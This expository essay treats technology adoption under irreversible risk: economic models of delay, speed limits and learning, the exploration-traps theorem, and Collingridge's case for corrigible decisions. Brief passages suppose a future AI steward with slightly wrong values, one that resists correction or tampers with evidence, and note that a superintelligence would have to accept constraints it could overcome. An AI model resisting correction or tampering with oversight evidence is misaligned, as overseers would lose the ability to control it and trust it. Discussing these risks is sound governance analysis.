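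| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks; deliberate scaling up; flexibility, without entrenchment; no loss of resilience |
| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities |
| Respecting autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; subjects' influence over the experiment; freedom to withdraw |
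| Justice | Protection of vulnerable people; fair sharing of hazards and benefits; reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

He offers these as a framework for argument and accepts that strong reasons can override any of them. A steward could meet several of them more easily than a modern government could, including monitoring, gradual scaling and clear responsibility. The conditions on autonomy are harder for it to meet. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, on biofuels, notes that the word "experiment" implies something people can stop or withdraw from. Someone who stops using a device still cannot withdraw from a labour market in which employers now expect everyone to own one.

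Some of the conditions also make it harder to learn about harms. DES harmed unborn children, who are especially vulnerable, and a trial that excluded pregnant women would never have found that harm. If the steward then approved the drug for general use, it would be testing the drug on pregnant women anyway, with less supervision. Freedom to withdraw causes a similar problem, because the people a technology makes miserable may leave first, which would make the technology look better than it is. The steward could ask people who leave to stay in contact, but it could not fairly force them to.

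Gradual release also gives some people a technology before others. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the request of the US government, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). In September Google at first withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). There are good security reasons for choosing the first users carefully, but a chosen group can gain a lead over its competitors, and its experience may be a poor guide to everyone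 else's. Where security allows it, a lottery would be fairer and would give the steward better evidence, because the first users would resemble the other entrants.

Measuring slow effects on health, friendship or political judgment requires recording people's private lives for decades. The comparison group needs the same scrutiny as the users, so even people who refuse a technology would be watched. Sheahan's judges read only conversations from users whose settings allowed it. A steward that respected such choices would lack data on some people, probably those who cared most about privacy. The surveillance may also do harm, for instance by making people more timid. The trials could not detect this harm, because the steward would be watching both groups equally.

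## How fast to adopt when harm may be irreversible

A staged rollout limits how many people a new technology can hurt before anyone notices. The steward must still decide how long each stage lasts and how many people take part. In economic models of this choice, the best pace depends mainly on whether people can learn that a technology is harmful without using it, and whether they can stop using it once they know.

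### What waiting is worth

In a simple example, a technology would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 20 per cent chance that it also does damage of 4 in each period. The steward discounts second-period results to 0.9 of their value. The expected gain in one period is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, so adopting now and keeping the technology is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. Adopting it only in the second period is worth 0.18. If nobody will learn anything new, the steward should adopt now.

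Now suppose that research during the first period will reveal whether the technology is harmful, even if nobody is using it. A steward that waits will adopt later only if the technology is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72. If adoption is irreversible, adopting now is still worth only 0.38, because the steward can't undo it when the results arrive, so the steward should wait. The prospect of learning the results raises the value of waiting from 0.18 to 0.72. The difference, 0.54, is the option value of waiting, the extra value of keeping later choices open until the steward knows more.

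If the steward could withdraw the technology, it should adopt now and stop if the news is bad, which has an expected value of 0.2 + 0.72 = 0.92. With the same uncertainty, it should therefore delay only if adoption is irreversible. In that case, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 15 per cent.

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the land's value should give extra weight to preserving it, even if the planner is not averse to risk. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

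*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) examines how widely the result holds. It holds for all-or-nothing decisions and when benefits rise in proportion to the scale of adoption. For other cases, several economists had argued that expecting better information could justify a *less* flexible first choice. Narain and colleagues replied that some of the supposed exceptions relied on conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for the result, and that the two genuine exceptions were probably unimportant in practice.

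Two limits of the argument for delay matter more for a steward. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. The argument also assumes that the information arrives whatever the planner does, but if people can learn about a harm only by using the technology, a planner who waits learns nothing about it.

### Learning by waiting

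Technologies spread gradually, and evidence about them accumulates gradually too. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models both processes. Every sector of an economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be one that eventually causes a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. When a disaster happens, some of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one.

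Let *μ* be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. It changes over time according to

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*),

where *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if one is coming. Each quiet year makes a disaster less likely, because a dangerous technology would have had another year in which to show itself. If *λ* is 0.05, so that a disaster would take twenty years to arrive on average, a starting probability of 20 per cent falls to about 11 per cent after fifteen quiet years and to 3 per cent after forty-three. This is learning by waiting, because *μ* falls at the same speed however many sectors have adopted.

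Before a disaster, a planner who counts all the harm should let a sector switch when

*αQ*_N − *Q*_O > *μλη* [ *Q*_O/(*ρ* − *g*_O) + (*d* − *α*)*Q*_N/(*ρ* − *g*_N) ].

*Q*_O and *Q*_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, and *g*_O and *g*_N are their growth rates. *α* measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and *d* is the damage it does there after a disaster, per unit of quality. The planner discounts the future at the rate *ρ*. The left side is the extra output from switching this year. On the right, *μλ* is the chance per year that the disaster strikes, and *η* is the probability that the sector cannot then switch back. The bracket is what the sector loses if it cannot switch back, which is the old technology's output forever plus the damage in excess of what the new technology produces. Dividing by *ρ* − *g* turns a yearly amount that grows at rate *g* into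 its present value.

In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent probability of disaster. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they wanted to include lesser harms. They also assume that half of all uses are irreversible, that damages range evenly from one to five times a sector's output, and that the discount rate is 4 per cent. The old and new technologies start out equally good, and the old one grows at 2 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

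Solving the condition for the least and the most damaging sectors gives more exact dates, and shows what happens if only 5 per cent of uses are irreversible:

| Growth of the new technology | Irreversible uses | First sector adopts | Last sector adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 50% | Year 18 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | 50% | Year 9 | Year 59 |
| 2.6% | 5% | Year 4 | Year 15 |
| 3.8% | 5% | Year 1 | Year 24 |

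The third row is easy to check by hand. Take the most damaging sector, where *d* = 5, and set *α* = 1 and *Q*_N = 1. After *t* years without a disaster, *Q*_O = e^(−0.006*t*) and *μ* = 1/(1 + 4e^(0.05*t*)). In year 15, *Q*_O is 0.914 and *μ* is 0.106. The gain from switching is 1 − 0.914 = 0.086. The expected loss is

0.106 × 0.05 × 0.05 × (0.914/0.02 + 4/0.014) ≈ 0.088,

so the sector should wait a little longer. In year 16 the gain is 0.092 and the expected loss is 0.084, so it should already have switched. The crossing comes soon after year 15. With half of uses irreversible, the expected loss in year 15 would have been ten times as large.

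The starting probability of disaster matters about as much as the share of irreversible uses, because the condition multiplies the two. Cutting the probability from 20 to 2 per cent, while half of uses remain irreversible, would bring full adoption forward to about year 14. Better forecasting is still no substitute for making technologies easier to withdraw, because it does not lower the probability on average. For every five technologies that start at 20 per cent, a perfect forecaster would cut the probability to zero for four and raise it to 100 per cent for the fifth. Easier withdrawal reduces the expected loss from all five, including those the steward has misjudged.

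### Why a faster technology may need a slower start

In the table, the faster technology gets its first users sooner than the slower one. From about year 22, however, fewer sectors should be using the faster technology, even though it is more promising, and its last sector adopts it sixteen years after the slower one's last sector does.

One reason is that damage in the model is proportional to the technology's quality. For example, a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. For a sector that cannot switch back, the present value of the worst net damage is 4/0.014 ≈ 286 times a year's output if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent, and 4/0.002 = 2,000 times if it grows at 3.8 per cent. The other reason is that when benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, most of their value lies in the distant future, so the planner gives up only a small part of it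 by waiting ten years. Acemoglu and Lensman proved that optimal adoption at any given date falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate.

The result holds only if the damage is large. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the technology's output, the planner should adopt faster when growth is faster, because it would eventually want the technology even after a disaster. But if the size of the damage is uncertain, the planner should wait longer, even if the chance of large damage is small.

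Two of the model's assumptions probably exaggerate the case for delay. One is that damage grows with the quality of the technology, though better engines, for example, did not make the lead in petrol more poisonous. The other is that a sector that cannot switch back suffers the damage forever, though governments did eventually remove the lead. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption may be right if regulation can prevent misuse.

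Other features of a steward's situation would justify more delay. An order meant to last a very long time would presumably discount its future less. In the 2.6 per cent case with half of uses irreversible, lowering the discount rate from 4 to 3 per cent moves full adoption from year 43 to year 61. The belief equation also leads to too much optimism about slow harms. It gives the first year without observed harm as much weight as the twentieth, but with a harm as slow to appear as that of DES, the first ten such years should not have reassured anyone.

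Fast progress can be a reason to delay adoption even when there is no danger of disaster. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company deciding whether to install an AI system. If the installed system would receive only a small share of later improvements, faster progress can make it better to wait for the next version. A small pilot may still be worth its cost, because it teaches staff how to use the technology.

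### Learning by doing

The economist Joshua Gans objected that time alone may reveal very little. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, harm shows itself only through use. There are two periods, and the planner chooses what share *x* of possible uses to allow in the first. If the technology is harmful, the probability that the planner finds out by the second period is also *x*. With no sign of harm, the probability that the technology is harmful falls from *μ* to

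*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*].

If *x* is zero, this equals *μ*, and the planner has learned nothing. If *x* is one, this equals zero, and the planner knows that the technology is safe.

When adoption is reversible, the planner should either allow every use in the first period or allow none. Write *b* for the benefit, *d* for the damage and *δ* for the discount factor, the weight on the second period. Full early adoption is worth

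*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

since the planner will keep the technology only if it proves harmless. This is positive when

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the planner cannot learn from adopting, it should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 0.25. If it can learn, the limit rises to 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. Between 0.25 and 0.39, the planner should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is harmful. The January 2024 draft has *d* − *δb* in the denominator, which would give a limit of 0.61, but its derivation leads to *d* + *δb*. With a limit of 0.61, the planner would adopt fully at a probability of 0.5, even though the expected loss of 1 in the first period exceeds the expected gain of 0.45 in the second.

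When adoption is irreversible, full early adoption is right only if

*μ* ≤ *b* / [(1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*] = 1/6.7,

or about 0.15. This is the same limit as in the earlier example, where research supplied the answer. The reason is that when nearly everyone has adopted, a little more use teaches almost nothing of value. Above 0.15 the best choice is partial adoption. Maximising the model's expected payoff gives

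*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *μd*) / [2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)].

For a 20 per cent probability of harm, this comes to 69 per cent of uses. That is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for none. When research could reveal the harm without anyone using the technology, the best choice at the same probability was to allow no early use at all. Some early adoption remains worthwhile up to a probability of about 0.29. (Gans's formula puts this limit at 0.33, but above 0.29 the expected losses outweigh the value of what the planner learns.)

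So the two kinds of learning can call for opposite policies. The published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), likewise concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially of technologies that people can abandon. Economic Policy's summary for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, goes further, finding "no reason to delay" when only real use can reveal the harm. That is too strong if adoption is irreversible, because a planner who would otherwise have adopted the technology fully should then hold some uses back. In the same situation, a planner who would otherwise have refused it may have reason to allow a few uses.

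The right model depends on the harm. Gans accepts that "lab learning", his name for learning outside the market, works for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in ordinary life. He thinks it works poorly when harm depends on how people respond to a technology and to one another. A steward with good simulations could study more harms in the laboratory, but it would still have to learn about the effects of a device that shares moods mostly from people using it.

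The assumption that learning rises in proportion to use probably overstates the case for speed. It fits smog, which appears only when many people drive. But a trial of 30,000 people can reveal a fairly common side effect, and extending it to a billion would harm more people while adding little knowledge. In Gans's model, the planner also knows everything by the second period if everyone adopts in the first. That would not have been true of DES, whose harms took years to appear. With such a delay, rapid adoption exposes more people without revealing the harm any sooner.

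Gans adds that preparing remedies can partly replace learning. If a society has already invested in repairing a certain kind of harm, it gains less from discovering that harm early, so it has less reason to adopt a technology quickly just to learn about it.

### A speed limit for both kinds of learning

Most technologies offer some of each kind of learning. The two-period example can include both. Keep the 20 per cent probability of harm and irreversible adoption, and let research have an independent chance *r* of revealing the harm, in addition to the chance *x* that use reveals it. The expected value of allowing a share *x* of uses early is then

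0.72 − 0.34*x* − 0.54(1 − *r*)(1 − *x*)².

The second term is the loss from committing early, and the third is the loss from remaining ignorant. If research reveals nothing, the best *x* is 69 per cent. If research has an even chance of success, the best *x* falls to 37 per cent. Once that chance reaches 69 per cent, the steward should allow no early use. A steward whose research is likely to succeed should therefore adopt more slowly at first, because it has less to learn from its citizens' experience.

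*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a much more general treatment. A developer chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back down. The developer learns from both the scale reached so far and the time that has passed. These may interact, since a side effect may become visible only after both wide use and enough years. A regulator also learns from scale and time, but never knows more than the developer does.

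The misaligned developer agrees with the regulator about which results are good or bad, but gives relatively more weight to large gains and less to large losses. A firm might do this because it keeps the profits from success while the public bears most of the harm from failure.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's remedy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology's scale based on what it has learned so far. The developer may scale up to the cap without paying anything but may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it were running the project itself with only its own knowledge. The cap can rise quickly after good news and stop rising after bad news.

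When a regulator does not know what a developer has learned or exactly what it wants, a cap on scale has the best worst case of any policy, though a carefully designed tax might work better against one particular developer. Under a cap, a developer with no private knowledge can do no worse for the public than the regulator would have done alone. Because the developer cares less about harm than the public does, any reason that persuades it to stay below the cap would also persuade the public.

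Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive cap is also the only one that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later, provided there are finitely many possible scales. This matters because a developer who expects the regulator to drop a rule has reason to act as if it were already gone.

Slow adoption can also leave time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate, which may be lower once the technology is in wide use. The regulator recalculates its cap to account for that rate, and the guarantees still hold.

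### When the steward is the developer

Some of these results arise only because the developer and the public want different things. Acemoglu and Lensman also model firms that ignore part of the damage they cause. In their illustration, each firm counts only the square root of the social damage. Firms then complete adoption in about 31 years in one case where the planner would take 43, and in about 40 years in another where the planner would take 59. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, as when a platform makes money from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose taxes on early use, or a rule that bars use in the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

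*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a different conflict, in which developers and regulators disagree about how risky a product is. A tax equal to the expected harm cannot fully solve it, because the regulator cannot see what each developer expects. In the paper's solution, the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited test. If it chooses a test, it uses the results to decide whether to release the product or withdraw it.

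A steward that develops technologies itself and cares about all their harms would have no conflict with the public, so it would need none of these policies. It has nobody to tax, and its own plan would already follow the path that the regulator's cap would have set. The long delays in the table would remain, however, because Acemoglu and Lensman calculated them for a planner who already counts every harm, and Gans's results would remain for the same reason. Irreversible harm and missing knowledge would still limit the pace of adoption.

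The conflict returns if the steward's values are slightly wrong. The people of the order would then be in the regulator's position, facing a developer that knows far more than they do. An adaptive speed limit seems useful here because they would not need to know what the steward knows or how much its values differ from theirs, but its guarantee covers only a steward that ranks good and bad results as they do and is too keen on large gains. A steward with some unrelated goal might hold back a valuable technology or adopt a harmful one as fast as the cap allows. People would also need the power to enforce the cap, and evidence about the technology that the steward could not tamper with.

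Even then, the cap would have a serious drawback. It depends on what the people know, so the steward's better knowledge could slow adoption but never speed it up. If the steward discovered that a technology was safe but could not prove it in a way people could check, they would have to wait as long as if the steward had discovered nothing.

### Exploring a world with traps

So far the planner has known roughly what might go wrong. A steward exploring new technologies for thousands of years might not, and some of those technologies could lead to a trap, a state that no later action can undo. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) ask what can be guaranteed about a learning agent that knows almost nothing about its world in advance.

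Their agent acts, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and acts again, without ever restarting. Its world could follow any probabilistic rule a computer can calculate. The agent is "asymptotically optimal" if its behaviour approaches the best possible in *every* such world. Formally, *V*\* − *V* must approach zero with probability 1, where *V*\* is the best expected future reward available from the agent's present position and *V* is the future reward its own behaviour is expected to earn.

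To meet this demand, the agent has to do well only from wherever it has ended up, so an agent in a trap where no action earns any reward already meets it. Cohen and colleagues also assume "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's actual world never offers it a future in which its rewards stay close to the maximum for ever.

"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proves that, for any event, either the event eventually happens with certainty or an asymptotically optimal agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will be either destroyed or "incapacitated". The paper uses that word because a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself, so losing that ability would imply losing many others.

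The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan a computer could carry out, again and again, as long as it keeps getting chances to do so. Suppose it keeps getting chances to follow some plan but does so only seven times. Consider a second world that is identical to the real one until the eighth attempt, after which every reward is the maximum forever. Because the agent never makes that attempt, it would have the same experience in the second world and would pass up a perfect future at every opportunity. Under No Heaven, its own prospects stay clearly below perfection, so it would fail to become optimal in the second world. But the definition requires it to become optimal in all worlds. It must therefore make the eighth attempt, and by the same reasoning the ninth, and so on without end.

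If a plan keeps being available and has at least a chance *ε* of destroying the agent each time, the risks add up as they do for an order that keeps accepting new technologies, and the agent's chance of surviving forever is zero. A similar theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time, provided opportunities for destruction come up regularly.

The theorem implies that a steward cannot avoid disaster by exploring cleverly if it also insists on eventually finding the best course in every possible world. The theorem does not establish when the disaster would happen, and an agent might explore so rarely that it survived for a very long time. But that possibility is less reassuring for an order meant to last millions of years than for most others.

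The demand behind the theorem is extreme, though, because "everything" includes plans meant to destroy the order, and no sensible steward would try one to see whether paradise follows. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and accepted that he might be missing something wonderful. A steward could make the same choice by giving up the guarantee that it will eventually do as well as possible.

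Prior knowledge makes this choice more reasonable. The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable world in advance. A Bayesian agent weighs each possible world by its probability, and may decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should try the second action at the start, because doing so is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent should stop.

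If the date was step 200, the agent will never find out. A steward that relies on prior knowledge avoids the theorem in the same way and takes the same risk. It could avoid traps that it can predict from physics and history, but permanently refuse a harmless technology that resembles one. It could also walk into a trap that it had wrongly ruled out, because it would have seen no reason to be careful.

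Another approach is to leave exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it is more likely to hand control to the mentor for a while and watch what happens. The rest of the time, it does what it currently believes is best. They prove that Mentee's results eventually become at least as good as the mentor's, and that it asks for help less and less often.

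They also tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a penalty of 30 at every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over twenty runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps.

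Despite the guarantee, Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs, if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The mentor also has to be trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to parents who let a child explore where a mistake might break an arm but not a neck. Parents can do this because they already know the house. Human mentors could pass on what people have learned about poisons, epidemics and failed states, but with a technology nobody has used, they would be exploring too.

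## Keeping technological decisions reversible

Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma was to choose technologies by how easily people could put a mistake right. As Croy reports, he expressed this advice as three equivalent rules: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. Collingridge admitted that following them is usually expensive. Several measures help to compare decisions in this way:

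- *Monitoring cost* is the cost of watching for signs of a mistake.
- *Error cost* is the loss a mistake causes until somebody corrects it.
- *Response time* is how long a correction takes to work.
- *Control cost* is the cost of applying the remedy.
- *Flexibility* is the range of alternatives that a decision leaves open.
- *Insensitivity to error* means that people can find and remedy a mistake quickly, and that its costs "make little difference to the final pay-off".

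According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge preferred the option with low fixed costs when nobody knows the control cost in advance, because people lose less if they have to abandon it.

Collingridge used "corrigible" to describe decisions, but AI researchers use it to describe systems. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes corrigibility in AI safety as a system's disposition to tolerate or even assist its operators' corrections, including those that conflict with its current objectives. A steward could have either kind of corrigibility without the other. For example, it might accept every correction but have already built one enormous dam on which everybody depended, so that people could change its plans but not the dam. It might also resist all correction while approving only technologies that are easy to withdraw. A superintelligent agent is also harder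 to make corrigible than a power station because, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out, the agent would have to accept constraints that it could overcome.

Even an easy remedy is useless if nobody with authority hears the complaint. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for an institution's capacity to connect a well-founded challenge to a decision that can change practice. An advisory panel does not provide this capacity if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment.

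### Four large power stations or eighty small ones

Suppose an order expects to need 4,000 megawatts of new generating capacity in ten years. It could build four large stations of 1,000 megawatts, which cost £2 billion each and take ten years to build, so it would have to start now. Or it could build eighty small stations of 50 megawatts, which cost £125 million each and take two years. The small stations cost a quarter more for the same capacity, but the order could wait until year eight to start building. By then it would have a much better forecast, though we can assume it would still build four small stations too many if demand turned out to be low.

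| Capacity needed in year ten | Large stations | Small stations |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 MW, as forecast | £8 billion | £10 billion |
| 1,000 MW | £8 billion, with 3,000 MW idle | £3 billion, with 200 MW idle |
| 6,000 MW | £8 billion, and 2,000 MW short for eight years | £15 billion, with no shortage |

If the forecast is right, the large stations save £2 billion. If the order needs only 1,000 megawatts, one large station would have been enough, so the error cost is £6 billion, compared with £0.5 billion for small stations. Monitoring costs the same either way, since the order only has to watch demand. The response time is ten years for large stations and two for small ones, so a forecast that is too low causes a long shortage only with the large ones. The small stations are also more flexible, because the order can change the design or stop building after any of them.

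Let *p* be the chance that the order needs only 1,000 megawatts, and suppose that otherwise the forecast is right. The large stations cost £8 billion either way. The small ones cost £(10 − 7*p*) billion on average, which is less than £8 billion when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

An order that is good at stopping projects can reasonably take more risk. If it notices in year five that demand will be low and cancels three half-built stations, the large plan costs £5 billion instead of £8 billion. The small stations are then cheaper on average only if *p* is above 50 per cent.

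Human institutions often fail to stop projects in time. *Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016) describes the Yacyretá dam between Argentina and Paraguay, which took from 1973 to 2011 to complete. The World Bank, one of its lenders, later concluded that on several occasions it had had a good case for stopping the project before the main works were too far advanced. A steward might find it easier to stop, since it would not risk losing an election by admitting a mistake.

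### Nuclear power, tower blocks and the space shuttle

Nuclear power had all four of Collingridge's signs that a technology is inflexible: large units, long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. In a 1983 book he examined its history in Britain, the United States and France, and concluded that mistakes in a nuclear programme were bound to be expensive and slow to correct. He thought the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, was even less flexible and that governments should stop developing it.

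But governments may have wanted nuclear power partly because of these features, since a few large plants suit central control. A steward could develop the same preference, because four stations are easier to supervise than eighty and the people who depend on them have fewer ways to do without the steward's help.

British councils built tower blocks in the 1950s and 1960s, often from factory-made concrete panels, and the government paid higher subsidies for taller buildings. In May 1968 a gas explosion blew out a wall on the eighteenth floor of Ronan Point, a new block in east London. One corner of the building collapsed from top to bottom, killing four people. Councils then had to strengthen or demolish other blocks of similar design. Factory production had sped up construction, but it had also repeated the same weakness in many places before anyone discovered it.

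The United States came to rely on the space shuttle as its single way of reaching orbit. NASA had planned dozens of flights a year to spread the fixed costs, but it never managed more than nine. To give the shuttle enough payloads, the government moved satellites onto it and cut production of ordinary rockets. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, no shuttle flew for 32 months, and the country had few other ways to launch large satellites.

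Collingridge feared a repeat with the National Aero-Space Plane, a proposed craft that would fly from a runway into orbit. According to *Organizational Dynamics and the Evolutionary Dilemma between Diversity and Standardization* (Conesa, 1998), he warned that it would probably have "such large sunk costs that it will have to be used intensively". The government later cancelled the programme before any prototype flew.

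### Can anyone know what correctability is worth?

Croy thinks that this advice depends on the forecasts that Collingridge ruled out. To choose the most corrigible path, people must know roughly what correction will cost on each. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the damage that pollution from cars would do or the cost of monitoring it. People also have to decide how much to spend on corrigibility, since they cannot spend all their money on finding and fixing errors. If mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, they will have wasted what they spent. In the power station example, whoever orders the stations should choose large ones if they expect the forecast to be right 90 per cent of the time. And when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS treatment, Croy thinks it may be reasonable to accept less flexibility.

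Keeping options open has a similar problem. Croy argues that every decision closes some options and opens others, and that the number of options is always practically infinite. A city that tears up its tram tracks loses the trams but gains room for buses and bicycles. The city cannot count its options to judge whether it has become more flexible. It wants to keep the options that will prove desirable, which it cannot identify without some idea of the future.

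Croy adds that people in complete ignorance have no reason to prefer any path, including a corrigible one, and might as well choose at random. If they know enough to choose, they can already make some predictions. He recommends developing a varied set of technologies, some of them corrigible, and reducing the variety as knowledge improves. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, also objects that designers of a flexible technology need foresight about the problems it may have to adapt to.

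Collingridge's best reply is that flexibility can be "judged from the system itself". An engineer can read a power station's size, lead time, capital cost and need for special infrastructure from the plans, without knowing what will go wrong. A ten-year lead time slows the response to a bad demand forecast, a design fault or a change in public opinion. Ansar and colleagues borrow a similar point from the writer Nassim Taleb, that it is easier to see that a porcelain cup is fragile than to predict what will break it.

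*A further challenge for adaptation* describes how London's flood planners applied this reasoning in the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. For each strategy, they asked at what point it would stop working and which alternatives would still be available then. They did not need to know when that point would come, but they did know that the danger was high water, so the method deals with uncertainty better than with ignorance.

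Large projects provide some evidence that visible features predict trouble. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the final and estimated costs of 11,011 projects, allowing for inflation. They expected projects made of many identical units, such as solar farms, to do better than those built to order for one site:

| Type of project | Number | Average final cost as a multiple of the estimate | Share that ran more than 50% over |
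|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 1.18 | 15% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |

These differences are large enough to change the choice in the power station example. The four large stations would cost £17.6 billion if they ran over budget by as much as the average nuclear project, while the eighty small ones would cost £10.1 billion if they did as well as the average solar project. The small stations would then be cheaper even if the demand forecast was exactly right.

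Dams show how little planners may learn from experience. Ansar and colleagues studied 245 large dams, which took 8.6 years to build on average. Planners typically expected benefits to exceed costs by 40 per cent, but cost overruns wiped out that margin for 47 per cent of the dams. Cost forecasts did not improve between 1934 and 2007. Planners of the Guavio dam in Colombia tested the effect of a 15 per cent rise in costs, but the dam cost about six times the estimate.

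The evidence is limited, however, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not directly measure how modular each type of project was. Fossil-fuel stations are often large, yet they exceeded their estimates by much less than dams did. IT projects involve no heavy construction, yet on average they cost 1.73 times their estimates. An overrun also measures only the error in predicting what something costs to build, not the harm it does to society or the cost of getting rid of it.

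Lead time is also less fixed than the reply suggests. Britain regularly built its early nuclear stations in under five years, according to *Why British nuclear flopped*, while Hinkley Point C will have taken at least thirteen. A steward could shorten lead times by changing institutions as well as machines. Engineers can also make an inflexible technology somewhat more flexible. *Minimizing the Cost of Innovative Nuclear Technology Through Flexibility* (Cardin, Steer and colleagues, 2010) modelled a park of experimental reactors and found that flexible design and deployment significantly reduced the expected cost of its electricity.

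Leaded petrol is a harder case for Collingridge's reply, because at first it had none of the four marks. The additive went into ordinary petrol a few grams at a time, and the new fuel was on sale fourteen months after the discovery, yet removing it took a century. Cane toads were also small and cheap, and needed no infrastructure. The four marks identify technologies that are hard to correct because each unit is big, but miss those that become hard to correct by spreading in small units.

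A steward could look for other visible features, such as whether something reproduces, persists in the environment or is easy to copy. The stability of CFCs, for example, was a reason to expect that a mistake with them would last a long time, whatever it turned out to be.

With these additions, the reply answers about half of Croy's objection. Comparing the features of two technologies can show which would be easier to abandon, but not how much extra the easier one is worth. That depends on how likely and how serious the mistakes are. Planners can estimate this roughly from records of similar projects, and a steward with better forecasts than human planners could improve on the estimate. For a device that lets people share moods, though, the steward would mostly be guessing. Croy's advice to keep several alternatives, some of them corrigible, seems right in that case, because it requires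 less foresight than finding the single best design.

### What a steward could maintain, and at what price

Human governments seldom spend much on keeping their decisions reversible, because they pay now and a later government gets the benefit. A steward that planned for centuries could do considerably more.

The steward could keep older technologies working and older skills in practice. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars around 2000, then resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. In Japan, carpenters rebuild the wooden shrines at Ise about every twenty years, so each generation learns the craft by working alongside the previous one.

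If the older technology costs 40 per cent more than the new one and supplies 5 per cent of output, keeping it in use raises total costs by 2 per cent. If its capacity can double every two years, it could replace the new technology in about nine years. Starting from 0.05 per cent of output, this would take about twenty-two years. The larger reserve allows a much faster response, but more people have to work with worse tools or accept a worse service. The older technology may also cause harms, and keeping it as a fallback would mean accepting them.

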